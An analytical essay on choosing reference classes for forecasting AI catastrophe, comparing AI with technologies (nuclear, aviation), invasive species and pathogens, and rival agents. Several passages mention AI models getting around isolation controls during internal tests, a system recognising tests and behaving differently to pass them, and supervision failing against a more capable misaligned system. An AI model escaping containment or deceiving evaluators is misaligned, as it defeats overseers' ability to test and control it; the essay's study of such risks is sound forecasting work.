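# Tools, organisms or rival agents: which past cases should forecasts of AI catastrophe start from?

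## What a reference class is and the four properties of agency

Reference class forecasting is a way of estimating how likely something is from how often it happened in similar past cases. The past cases are the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the base rate. Insurers set car premiums this way, and governments use the method to predict what a railway will cost. The method is harder to apply to the question of whether highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause a catastrophe, because there is no long record of such systems. Forecasters have to use the record of something else, usually the accident history of earlier technologies, the spread of organisms into new places, or conflict between human groups. Their estimate can change a lot depending on which one they choose.

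### A forecast for one driver

Suppose a parent wants to know the chance that their 17-year-old daughter will be a driver in a crash that kills anyone over the next year. She expects to drive 5,000 miles in that time. The parent first picks a reference class, such as American drivers aged 16 to 19, and then an exposure unit, which is what the denominator of the base rate counts. Here the unit could be people or miles.

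Teenage drivers look safer than older drivers per person but more dangerous per mile. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's compilation *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) gives both rates for 2022. Per 100,000 people, 18.6 drivers aged 16 to 19 were in fatal crashes, compared with 22.5 aged 20 to 34. Per 100 million miles, the figure is 7.5 for the teenagers, 5.1 for drivers in their twenties and 1.9 for those aged 30 to 59. Teenagers drive less than almost anyone else, so the rate per person understates the danger of each mile they drive. Since the daughter will certainly drive, miles are the better unit. At 7.5 per 100 million miles, her risk of being in a fatal crash over 5,000 miles is about 1 in 2,700.

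The parent can also adjust for her sex and age. The IIHS rate is 5.2 for girls aged 16 to 19, against 9.2 for boys. She is also at the younger end of that group. *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, a 2017 brief from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports 3.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for ages 16 and 17 in 2014 and 2015, and 2.47 for ages 18 and 19. The pooled rate is about 2.8, so the rate for the younger drivers is roughly a third above the group's average. Applying the same proportional increase to the girls' rate gives about 7.0 per 100 million miles, or 1 in 2,900. That assumes the effects of sex and age are independent, which the parent cannot check from either table.

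The pooled AAA rate for teenagers is 2.8 and the IIHS rate is 7.5, mostly because their mileage figures differ. The yearly counts of drivers in fatal crashes, which are very well recorded, are not far apart (about 2,760 in the earlier period and 3,202 in 2022). But the AAA figures imply that teenagers drove about 99 billion miles a year, while IIHS has 43 billion, from a different travel survey. Teenagers may have driven less by 2022, but a fall of more than half seems unlikely. With the lower rate, the parent's starting figure would have been 1 in 7,200.

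### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the idea, called this the outside view. The forecaster starts from a class of cases and then turns to the particulars. A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from the particulars, meaning the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. People now also use "outside view" for looser kinds of argument (see the glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI), but the evidence supports the method in its narrow sense.

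Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which leads to two opposite errors. People take too few risks because they judge each gamble alone when they could pool many. They also make forecasts that are too optimistic because they anchor on a plan and a story of how it will succeed. Kahneman and Lovallo conclude that if people are equally skilled at forecasting from the details of a plan (the inside view) and from the statistics of similar cases (the outside view), "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff quotes this sentence in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for AI risk, to defend the use of base rates.

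*Beware the 'inside view'* gives the standard illustration, which is a failure of Kahneman's own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest. Fox's own written guess, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as the others', because he had not connected what he knew about similar teams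 to the forecast.

Kahneman calls the close match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke. His argument is more general. A big project can go wrong in many ways, each too improbable to plan for, but together they make it likely that something will. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies delayed his team. Nobody could have listed these in advance, but the completion times of earlier teams already reflected similar delays.

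Large construction projects supply better data. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. The errors neither scatter on both sides of zero nor shrink as methods improve, as they would if poor data caused them. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. Forecasting from the outcomes of finished projects bypasses both.

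He also concedes that a forecast from past cases can miss an outcome more extreme than anything in the record, and that a suitable class is hard to find for a new and unfamiliar technology. Both weaknesses apply fully to AI. The evidence in the project literature also concerns people who are too hopeful about their own plans, whereas someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe may have no plan to be hopeful about, and could be biased in either direction. The weaker claim that a base rate shows, in Kahneman's words, "where the ballpark is" does carry over to AI. He adds the condition that the forecaster must have chosen the class properly.

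### One event, many classes

The daughter in the example is a driver aged 16 to 19, a girl, a 17-year-old, a resident of some town and perhaps the owner of an old car. Each description puts her in a different class, with a different rate of fatal crashes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but this doesn't settle the choice when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. IIHS has a rate per mile for girls aged 16 to 19, the AAA Foundation has one for 16- and 17-year-olds of both sexes, and neither has one for 17-year-old girls. If we keep narrowing the class, we end up with one person, who has no crash record from which to estimate a rate.

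Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects nearly everyone, not only people who define probability as a frequency. People who treat probability as a degree of belief still need a reason to hold one degree rather than another, and Hájek objected that the accounts that escape the problem do so by putting hardly any constraint on what to believe. He proposed that probability is always relative to a condition. A driver has one chance of crashing given that she is a girl and another given that she is 17, but no unconditional chance. This removes the theoretical problem, but Hájek admits that a practical one remains, because the parent has to act on some number and the probability calculus doesn't determine which condition to use.

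Unprecedented events have the same trouble in a sharper form. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, nonetheless found several classes for it: failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, forced currency conversions. The essay that quotes him, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, denies that extinction through AI has any reference class at all. Its test for a good class is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion. A forecast is accurate to the degree that the process behind the future event resembles the process behind the past ones. Coin tosses sit at one end of that scale, car accidents further along and geopolitics further still. (The essay guesses that the choice of data moves a car-accident estimate by perhaps 20 percent.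 Judging by the mileage surveys above, that is too low.)

### Four properties of an agent

If forecasters choose past cases by how closely the processes resemble each other, they have to decide which resemblances matter. For harm that AI systems cause on their own initiative, four properties are the obvious candidates, because each changes how harm starts, spreads or stops.

Autonomy is the ability to act over time without a human directing each step. An aircraft autopilot, for example, can hold a course and altitude for hours while the crew do other things. Without that direction, no one is there to catch a mistake before the next step.

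Goal-directedness means selecting actions because they bring about an outcome, and changing those actions when something blocks them. A car's route planner is goal-directed in a limited way, since it finds another route to the same address when a road is closed. The past reliability of a safeguard, such as a fence, is a fair guide to its future reliability as long as whatever it holds back is not looking for a way through.

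Replication is making working copies of oneself, as an influenza virus does with the machinery of the cells it infects. A small failure can cause great harm when the thing involved can replicate. A bridge that collapses kills the people on or under it, whereas one infected traveller can start an epidemic.

Strategic adaptation is changing behaviour in response to what opponents do and are expected to do. A chess program, for example, picks each move by searching through its opponent's possible replies. Of the four properties, this one most weakens forecasts based on counting past cases. A defence may have held a hundred times, but that record is a weaker guide if opponents have since studied it.

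These properties come apart, as a few familiar cases show.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | yes | in part | no | no |
| Route planner | no | yes | no | no |
| Influenza virus | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chess program | in part | yes | no | yes |
| Rival human group | yes | yes | slowly | yes |

Some of the entries in the table are judgement calls. The autopilot corrects for a gust of wind, which looks like pursuing an outcome, but when its sensors fail it disconnects and leaves the flying to the pilots instead of searching for another way to hold altitude. The chess program acts alone, but only inside a game. Influenza keeps getting past human immunity because variants that antibodies fail to recognise leave more copies. This isn't strategy, because the virus population changes only in response to what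 immune systems have already done, and no virus plans ahead. Strategic adaptation never appears in the table without goal-directedness, and it is hard to see how it could, since an opponent is someone who stands between an agent and the outcome it pursues.

The scores measure how closely a past case resembles an autonomous AI system in kind, not how dangerous or capable it is. Influenza has two of the properties and has killed millions of people, while chess programs score at least as high and have killed nobody. A rat acts on its own, looks for food by another path when the first is blocked, breeds quickly and learns to avoid traps, yet no one expects rats to take control of a city. A forecaster has to estimate separately how strong an autonomous AI system would be.

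### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

Forecasts of AI disaster also differ in which outcome they predict. Extinction is the death of every human. A catastrophe, in the sense most useful for comparing cases, is an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within a decade, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Takeover means that AI systems gain control of most resources or decisions now in human hands, with or without deaths. A sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, but otherwise these outcomes can occur separately. For example, a plague could kill a tenth of humanity without leading to a takeover, and AI systems could come to run most of the economy without causing any deaths.

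Many writers also use the term existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Freitas-Groff points out that extinction is narrower, because it leaves out permanent disempowerment, and that takeover is in one respect broader, because people could in principle be better off in a world under AI control.

A reference class can be informative about one of these outcomes and useless for another. Asteroid impacts are relevant to extinction but not to control. Freitas-Groff estimates a rate for control from governments and corporations, because they hold large shares of the world's resources, but he draws no extinction rate from them. He estimates both rates from the arrival of a new and cleverer species. Accident records give plenty of information on malfunctions, but no technology has yet wiped out humanity, so any extinction rate based on them depends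 heavily on what the forecaster assumed beforehand.

Two forecasters who agree completely about the world can still publish different percentages if they use different exposure units. Freitas-Groff calculates some risks for the first ten or fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, and others for the arrival as a single event, however long the harm takes. The single-event figure is normally the highest because it also includes harm after year fifty.

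The cases come from three classes. The tool class covers past technologies, whose accident records are long and well documented but mostly concern things without goals. The organism class covers invasive species, pathogens and newly arrived species, all of which replicate, though few of them plan. The rival-agent class covers human groups, states and societies in conflict, which think about their opponents. Each case below gets a score of yes, in part or no on each of the four properties. The score describes whichever party corresponds to the AI system, for example the reactor rather than its operators, or the newcomers rather than the people they met.

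## Nuclear power and the safety record of technologies

Civil nuclear power is a good first case for the tool class because people feared a disaster from the start, operators have kept records throughout, and the severe accidents are few enough to list. Exposure is usually measured in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the world's total at 20,551 reactor-years, with 415 reactors in operation.

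### Counting severe accidents

Every list of serious reactor accidents includes the same three. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building held. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986, a steam explosion and fire destroyed a reactor that had no containment. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling and three cores melted. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page from the industry's trade body, counts only these three. Three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years is about one per 6,900.

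Sources with less of a stake in the industry get higher accident rates. Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018) adds a 1967 core melt at a power reactor near Dumfries in Scotland and counts through 2011. It finds four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one in 3,700. With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, leaves out Dumfries but counts each of the three Fukushima reactors separately. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a core.

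| What counts as an accident | Events | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three best-known accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 3 | 20,551 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Core melts in power reactors, Fukushima once (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Reactors with core damage, Fukushima three times (Wheatley and colleagues) | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Any core damage, Fukushima once (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

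The base rate of nuclear accidents therefore changes more than threefold depending on how an accident is defined and when the count ends, even though nobody disputes which past cases belong in the reference class.

All four rates are worse than the ones engineers had calculated. In probabilistic safety analysis, engineers estimate a plant's risk by listing the ways it could fail and multiplying the probabilities along each chain of failures. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first big study of this kind, which put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the record with a more cautious design figure of one in 10,000. At that rate, the world should have had about one core-damage event by then, but it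 had had between three and five.

### Fewer accidents, larger extremes

Three or four disasters can't show a trend, so researchers also study smaller accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated the dollar cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, counting each death as $6 million, and tracked those that cost at least $20 million. These became less frequent per operating reactor from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at two or three a year for every thousand reactors. Their 2016 paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, enlarged the dataset to 216 events and found much the same rate, or a little over one costly event a year worldwide.

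The median damage from costly accidents also fell around the time of Three Mile Island, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The American industry had responded to Three Mile Island with full simulators of each plant's control room and new emergency instructions, which plausibly stopped many middling failures from getting worse. Plants may also have begun to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anyone safer. But the largest accidents became more extreme, and Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of all the damage in the larger dataset.

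A Pareto distribution fits the accidents after 1980 well. Under it, the probability that a costly accident does more than *x* million dollars of damage is (20/*x*)^0.55. The exponent determines how quickly accidents become rarer as damage increases, and 0.55 is so low that an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima cost around $166 billion, and under the formula about 1 in 140 costly accidents is at least that large. With 388 reactors and three costly accidents a year per thousand reactors, an accident that large should happen about every 120 years. This implies a 50 percent chance of one within 85 years, which is inside the range of 60 to 150 years that Wheatley and colleagues published in 2016. Because the exponent is below 1, the distribution has no finite average. One new accident can cost more than all the earlier ones together, so the average cost of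 past accidents is a poor predictor of future costs.

Even this curve may underestimate the largest accidents. The "dragon kings" in the 2015 paper's title are extreme events that don't belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones, usually because one failure has set off others until the accident is out of control. Four radiation releases are well above the curve that fits the rest. But the statistical evidence that they belong to a separate distribution is weak, because it rests on 15 data points.

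It is surprisingly hard to show that reactor operators learned from experience. Rose and Sweeting tested two lists of incidents. On the longer one, with 99 events, the yearly chance of an incident at a given reactor fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, a modest gain given that the industry's accumulated experience grew 150-fold over the same years. The shorter list shows no learning, but with only 16 events it could easily miss a real improvement.

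Near misses give a more encouraging picture. Analysts estimate the probability that further failures would have turned each one into core damage, then add up these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues found in 2018 that the American rate, measured this way, fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated 2.3 core-damage events per thousand reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. The recent level is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps close to 1 per 100,000. But the method takes its probabilities from the same kind of safety analysis that had proved too optimistic before. Wheatley and colleagues also warn that it may miss rare accidents beyond anything the plant was designed for, such as Fukushima.

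Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. They calculate that new designs aimed at these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors. No accident record yet supports this projection.

The record since Fukushima is consistent with the nuclear industry having become safer, but doesn't establish it. Reactors ran for roughly 5,800 reactor-years between the end of 2011 and January 2026 without another core melt. Even at the old rate of one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of no melts over that period.

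### The airline record

Commercial aviation has improved much more steadily. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one passenger death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968 to 1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988 to 1997 and one per 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The risk has roughly halved every decade for five decades. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of safety agencies explain the decline.

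Aviation's safety gains don't come automatically with time. From 2018 to 2022, passengers died 36.5 times as often per boarding in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines in both groups can buy the same aircraft. A forecaster who applies the aviation trend to another technology is therefore also assuming that it will have institutions like aviation's.

### Why these records improve

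The hazards in nuclear power and aviation don't adapt to safeguards. A reactor core heats up because of the physics of its fuel, and engineers surround it with sealed metal tubes, a steel vessel up to 30 centimetres thick and a concrete building with walls at least a metre thick. A molten core may get through some of these barriers, but it doesn't search for the thinnest part of the wall or try another route after one fails. Gravity and metal fatigue don't adapt to an aircraft's design either, so in both industries a weakness usually stays fixed once engineers have fixed it.

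The harm from accidents in both industries is also limited. A crash kills people on board and sometimes people on the ground. The World Nuclear Association counts 30 deaths at Chernobyl within three months from the explosion and radiation poisoning. A United Nations group estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. At Fukushima the evacuation did more harm than the radiation. Wheatley and colleagues cite at least 573 deaths from the evacuation. The dollar costs of accidents have a very heavy tail, but even the worst accident in that tail falls far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

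Covid-19 was an unusual test of how far this limit depends on what does the harm. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that infections on passenger planes led to about 1,200 American deaths between June 2020 and February 2021. Most of the dead had not been passengers but had caught the virus from someone who had flown, or from someone further down the chain of infection. The airline fatality rate above leaves out these deaths, since the aircraft themselves were as safe as ever.

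Finally, people survive nuclear accidents and can work out what went wrong. Wheatley and colleagues (2015) describe how past accidents changed reactor design. After operators lost control of a small experimental reactor in Idaho in the 1950s, designers made it a rule that a reactor's reaction must slow down as its power rises. The 1957 Windscale fire in England led to the principle of several independent barriers against a radioactive release. In response to Fukushima, designers are moving towards reactors that can shed heat for long periods without mains power.

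### An accident with no survivors

Each of those lessons came after an accident. If the first severe accident with a technology would kill everyone, forecasters can't learn about it from the record.

One problem is that only survivors can study the safety record. Suppose 10,000 planets each adopt a new technology, which is harmless on half of them and has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone on each of the others. About 7,500 planets survive, and their historians all find a record with no extinction, whichever kind of technology they had. A historian could still reason that 5,000 of the surviving planets had the harmless technology and only 2,500 the dangerous one, and so raise her confidence that hers was harmless from a half to two thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether she can infer even this much from her own survival, and the same doubt applies to any count of past inventions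 that caused no extinction.

A second problem, separate from selection, is that today's rate of nuclear accidents reflects decades of repairs prompted by earlier accidents. If an AI catastrophe would leave no second chance, the better comparison is the rate before the first severe accident. For American reactors in the 1970s, that rate was 2.3 per thousand reactor-years, 46 times the official 1975 estimate. This figure somewhat overstates the risk beforehand because it treats the Three Mile Island meltdown as having been certain, but it is still far above 1 in 100,000.

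People can learn from near misses as well as from disasters. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant that melted down, the same tsunami caused major flooding, but one external power line survived and the operators kept control. Engineers can learn almost as much from that event as from a disaster. Such lessons apply to disasters as long as small failures resemble large ones. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the reforms after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but left extreme ones as bad as before, or worse.

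### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for putting AI in the tool class. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center 2025), which would put it in the organism class. They have also argued in an essay that AI extinction has no reference class, so they take no percentage from the history of technology. They predict that AI will spread slowly enough, and stay far enough under human control, for familiar methods to work.

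The essay's argument that AI will spread slowly begins with three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions then adapt to using it. The last stage takes longest. Factories needed about forty years to get much out of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and early failures slow it further. One of the essay's examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. If adoption takes decades, industries have plenty of time to learn from small accidents.

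Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading faster than this, because individual workers take up chatbots without waiting for their employers. A second reply seems stronger. A dangerous system can do harm before it spreads through the economy, because it runs first inside the company that built it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that got around the company's isolation controls in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests, and the main one was for internal research only. Slow diffusion limits how many hospitals depend on a model, but it did not prevent this incident. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the models were running under reduced safeguards, and that the harm was contained and investigators learned from it,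 as is supposed to happen with technologies in the tool class.

The essay argues that control depends on how much power people give to AI systems, however intelligent the systems are. People can audit and monitor them, limit their permissions, and build in circuit breakers that stop a process when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. Alexander objected that such control won't hold against a system much more capable than its supervisors if its aims differ from theirs. The safety records of reactors and airliners can't settle this disagreement, because those machines have no aims. Several of the measures come from computer security, where opponents study the defences, so the history of break-ins in that field would be a fairer test of the measures than the decline in airline deaths.

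Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with badly wrong goals would get the chance to do great damage. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They answer that nobody would give that much power to a system that hadn't proved reliable on smaller jobs, and that one that took its instructions so literally would fail early. Engineers normally build up trust in a machine this way, but the method depends on the machine behaving the same way in tests as in service. A reactor does, because it can't detect an inspection. A system that could recognise a test and had some reason to pass it would break the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, to be addressed through better audits and research into what goes on inside models. They may be right that engineers can solve it, but no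 accident record from the tool class shows that engineers have solved it before.

They advise governments to favor resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. Resilience suits harms that leave most of society intact. It helps less against an accident from which society could not recover, though the same measures might prevent some smaller accidents from growing into one.

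The two have since clarified their position. Their companion guide, published in September 2025, stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do roughly everything a human mind can, and that a system with that ability would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The dispute is now much narrower, since both sides accept the tool class for weaker systems and disagree about how soon the stronger ones will arrive.

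Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the writer admits to wanting this too. This wish may explain some of the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence for or against the argument.

### Scoring the reactor

A nuclear reactor is partly autonomous. Its core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, and automatic systems run much of the plant. But the reactor only continues a physical process and takes no new steps of its own.

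Goal-directedness: no. Molten fuel goes wherever heat and gravity take it. When a barrier stops it, it stays stopped.

Neutrons multiply inside a reactor's fuel, but a failing reactor doesn't replicate itself. Three cores melted at Fukushima because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three.

Strategic adaptation: no. Reactors changed a great deal after Three Mile Island, and it was engineers who changed them.

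## Invasive species and new pathogens

The main reason for comparing AI with organisms is that living things, unlike reactors and aircraft, make copies of themselves. Two large sets of records cover this class. Ecologists have catalogued thousands of species that people moved, on purpose or by accident, to regions where they had never lived, and researchers have compiled records of several hundred epidemics since 1600. The natural unit of exposure is the introduced species in the ecological record and the year in the epidemic record.

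### How often introductions succeed

A species that people bring to a new region may die out or establish itself, meaning that its population persists without further arrivals. An established species may stay rare and harmless or become invasive. The best-known estimate of these odds is the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed in the 1990s. Under this rule, about 10 percent of introduced species establish themselves and about 10 percent of those become invasive, so a newly introduced species has roughly a 1 percent chance of becoming invasive. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis focused on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

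Vertebrates invade much more successfully than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, checked all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people carried to the other continent established themselves there, and about half of those spread. About 25 percent therefore passed both steps, compared with the 1 percent the rule predicts.

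Jeschke and Strayer also found that people had carried only about 5 percent of the native vertebrates across. The chance of becoming invasive is one in four for an introduced species, but about one in 80 for a native species. Which figure a forecaster should apply to AI depends on the question. The one-in-80 figure would suit a forecast of whether an existing AI system will ever cause trouble outside its developer's control, and the one-in-four figure would suit a forecast of what happens once a system has got out.

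Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) argued in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* that the higher rates are inflated because many unsuccessful introductions go unreported, while invasive species attract attention. Williamson was defending his own rule, but the point is sound. If 10 of 20 recorded introductions succeeded and another 20 failed unnoticed, the success rate is 25 percent, not 50.

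Even so, missing failures would have to be very common for the tens rule to hold for mammals. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) found that both mammals and birds far exceeded the rule's prediction. The blog post *Mammals better invaders than birds* gives his figures for mammals as 79 percent and 63 percent.

| Group | Establish themselves | Of those, become invasive | Both |
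|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates moved between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Introduced mammals (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% | 50% |

Insects come closer to the rule. According to the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, about 10 percent of introduced insect species establish themselves, compared with about 33 percent of those that people chose carefully and released to control a pest. People also choose and maintain AI systems, so the rate for accidental introductions is probably the wrong one to use for AI.

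Studies also define "invasive" differently. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments, counts a species as invasive only if someone has documented harm. In its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) report more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500 are invasive. That is about 9.5 percent, close to the tens rule's 10 percent. The share is 6 percent for plants, 14 percent for vertebrates and 22 percent for invertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer's 50 percent for vertebrates is higher partly because they counted species that spread, whether or not anyone had documented harm.

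### From invasion to extinction

Invasive species contributed to 60 percent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only cause of 16 percent, according to Roy and colleagues. These are shares of extinctions, but someone who thinks of AI as an invader needs the share of invaders that cause an extinction.

According to the same assessment, at least 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions, in which a native species disappeared from some area. Those 218 are about one in 170 of the 37,000 established species, and one in 16 of the 3,500 that do documented harm. Undocumented cases would raise both rates, while counting only global extinctions would lower them.

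Islands account for 90 percent of the global extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2004), in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands*, studied 220 islands where the arrival of humans had already set off a wave of bird extinctions. A bird was more likely to have vanished from an island if more species of predatory mammal had become established there after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds that lived nowhere else. Rats and cats did much of the killing worldwide. Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of species extinctions* (2016) links introduced rodents to 75 extinctions and feral cats to 63.

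Blackburn and colleagues found no such relationship for the birds now under threat. They suggest that the species most vulnerable to introduced predators have already died out. A survey of the remaining birds would therefore make rats look less dangerous than they were, just as the surviving planets in the earlier thought experiment have no catastrophes in their records.

Invaders can destroy native species without hunting them. In the IPBES data, the most common mechanism of harm, at 27 percent, is a change in the ecosystem, such as the properties of its soil or water. Competition accounts for 24 percent and predation for 18. The same invader can also have very different effects in different places. The sea walnut, a comb jelly, helped cause the collapse of the Black Sea's anchovies by eating the plankton they fed on, but nothing similar happened in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North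 Sea.

People can sometimes eradicate an invasive species. Over the past century, 88 percent of eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded, and attempts against vertebrates did especially well. These were small, isolated places where the invader had nowhere else to go and no way to return. Most attempts in the sea and in connected waterways failed.

### The reproduction number

Whether a new species or pathogen becomes established depends partly on luck, and the mathematics is simplest for a disease. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Every chain of infection eventually dies out if R is 1 or less, but a chain can also die out early when R is above 1 if the first few people happen to infect nobody.

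To work out how often this happens, let *q* be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. It dies out if every case that the first person causes starts a chain that also dies out. The answer depends on how much people vary in the number they infect. A common assumption is that the numbers follow a geometric distribution, in which zero is the likeliest number and each higher number is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. In that case

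*q* = 1 / (1 + R − R*q*).

This has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = 1/R, and when R is above 1 the smaller one is correct. With R = 1.5, the first person infects nobody 40 percent of the time, and the chain eventually dies out two thirds of the time.

A single introduction therefore probably fails, but the chance that ten separate introductions all fail is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 percent. Preventing half of them doesn't help much, since five introductions still lead to a lasting outbreak 87 percent of the time. Lowering R is more effective. At R = 1.1 all ten fail 39 percent of the time, and at R = 1 they are certain to fail. *Quantifying the future risk of dengue under climate change in Japan* uses this threshold to count the days in a year when no large outbreak can start, however many infected travellers arrive.

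Harm from a machine fault grows roughly in proportion to the number of faulty machines. If ten aircraft of the same model develop a crack, the total damage is about ten times the damage from one, and it stops growing when the airline grounds them. A manufacturer can build the same bad part into thousands of aircraft, but a cracked aircraft doesn't produce more cracked aircraft. In an outbreak where each case infects 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5), one case leads to about a million new cases in the 34th round of infection, if there are still enough people to infect. The eventual size of an outbreak therefore depends very little on how many cases started it. Judging danger by how minor the first incidents were works for machines but not for things that replicate.

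When applied to animals, the formula wrongly treats each arrival as independent. Animals that can't find a mate leave no descendants, so a small founding group often dies out. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global dataset in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions failed. It also describes five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and whose descendants colonised the European continent in under thirty years. A computer program that can copy itself needs no mate, so the formula for a disease may suit it better than the record for birds.

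### Epidemics among frogs and people

The worst wildlife disease on record is caused by a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele and colleagues (2019) conclude that the disease contributed to the decline of at least 501 species over half a century, including 90 presumed extinct. Only 12 percent of the species that declined show signs of recovery, and 39 percent are still declining.

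The amphibian losses peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the fungus responsible, a chytrid, until the 1990s. *Witnessing extinction in real time* is a biologist's account of a site in Central America in December 1996. The forest was intact and the weather was perfect, but frogs were dying in the researchers' hands and nobody there knew why. The usual defence is to learn from early cases, but that requires someone to recognise what the cases have in common, and here nobody did until the worst of the die-off was over.

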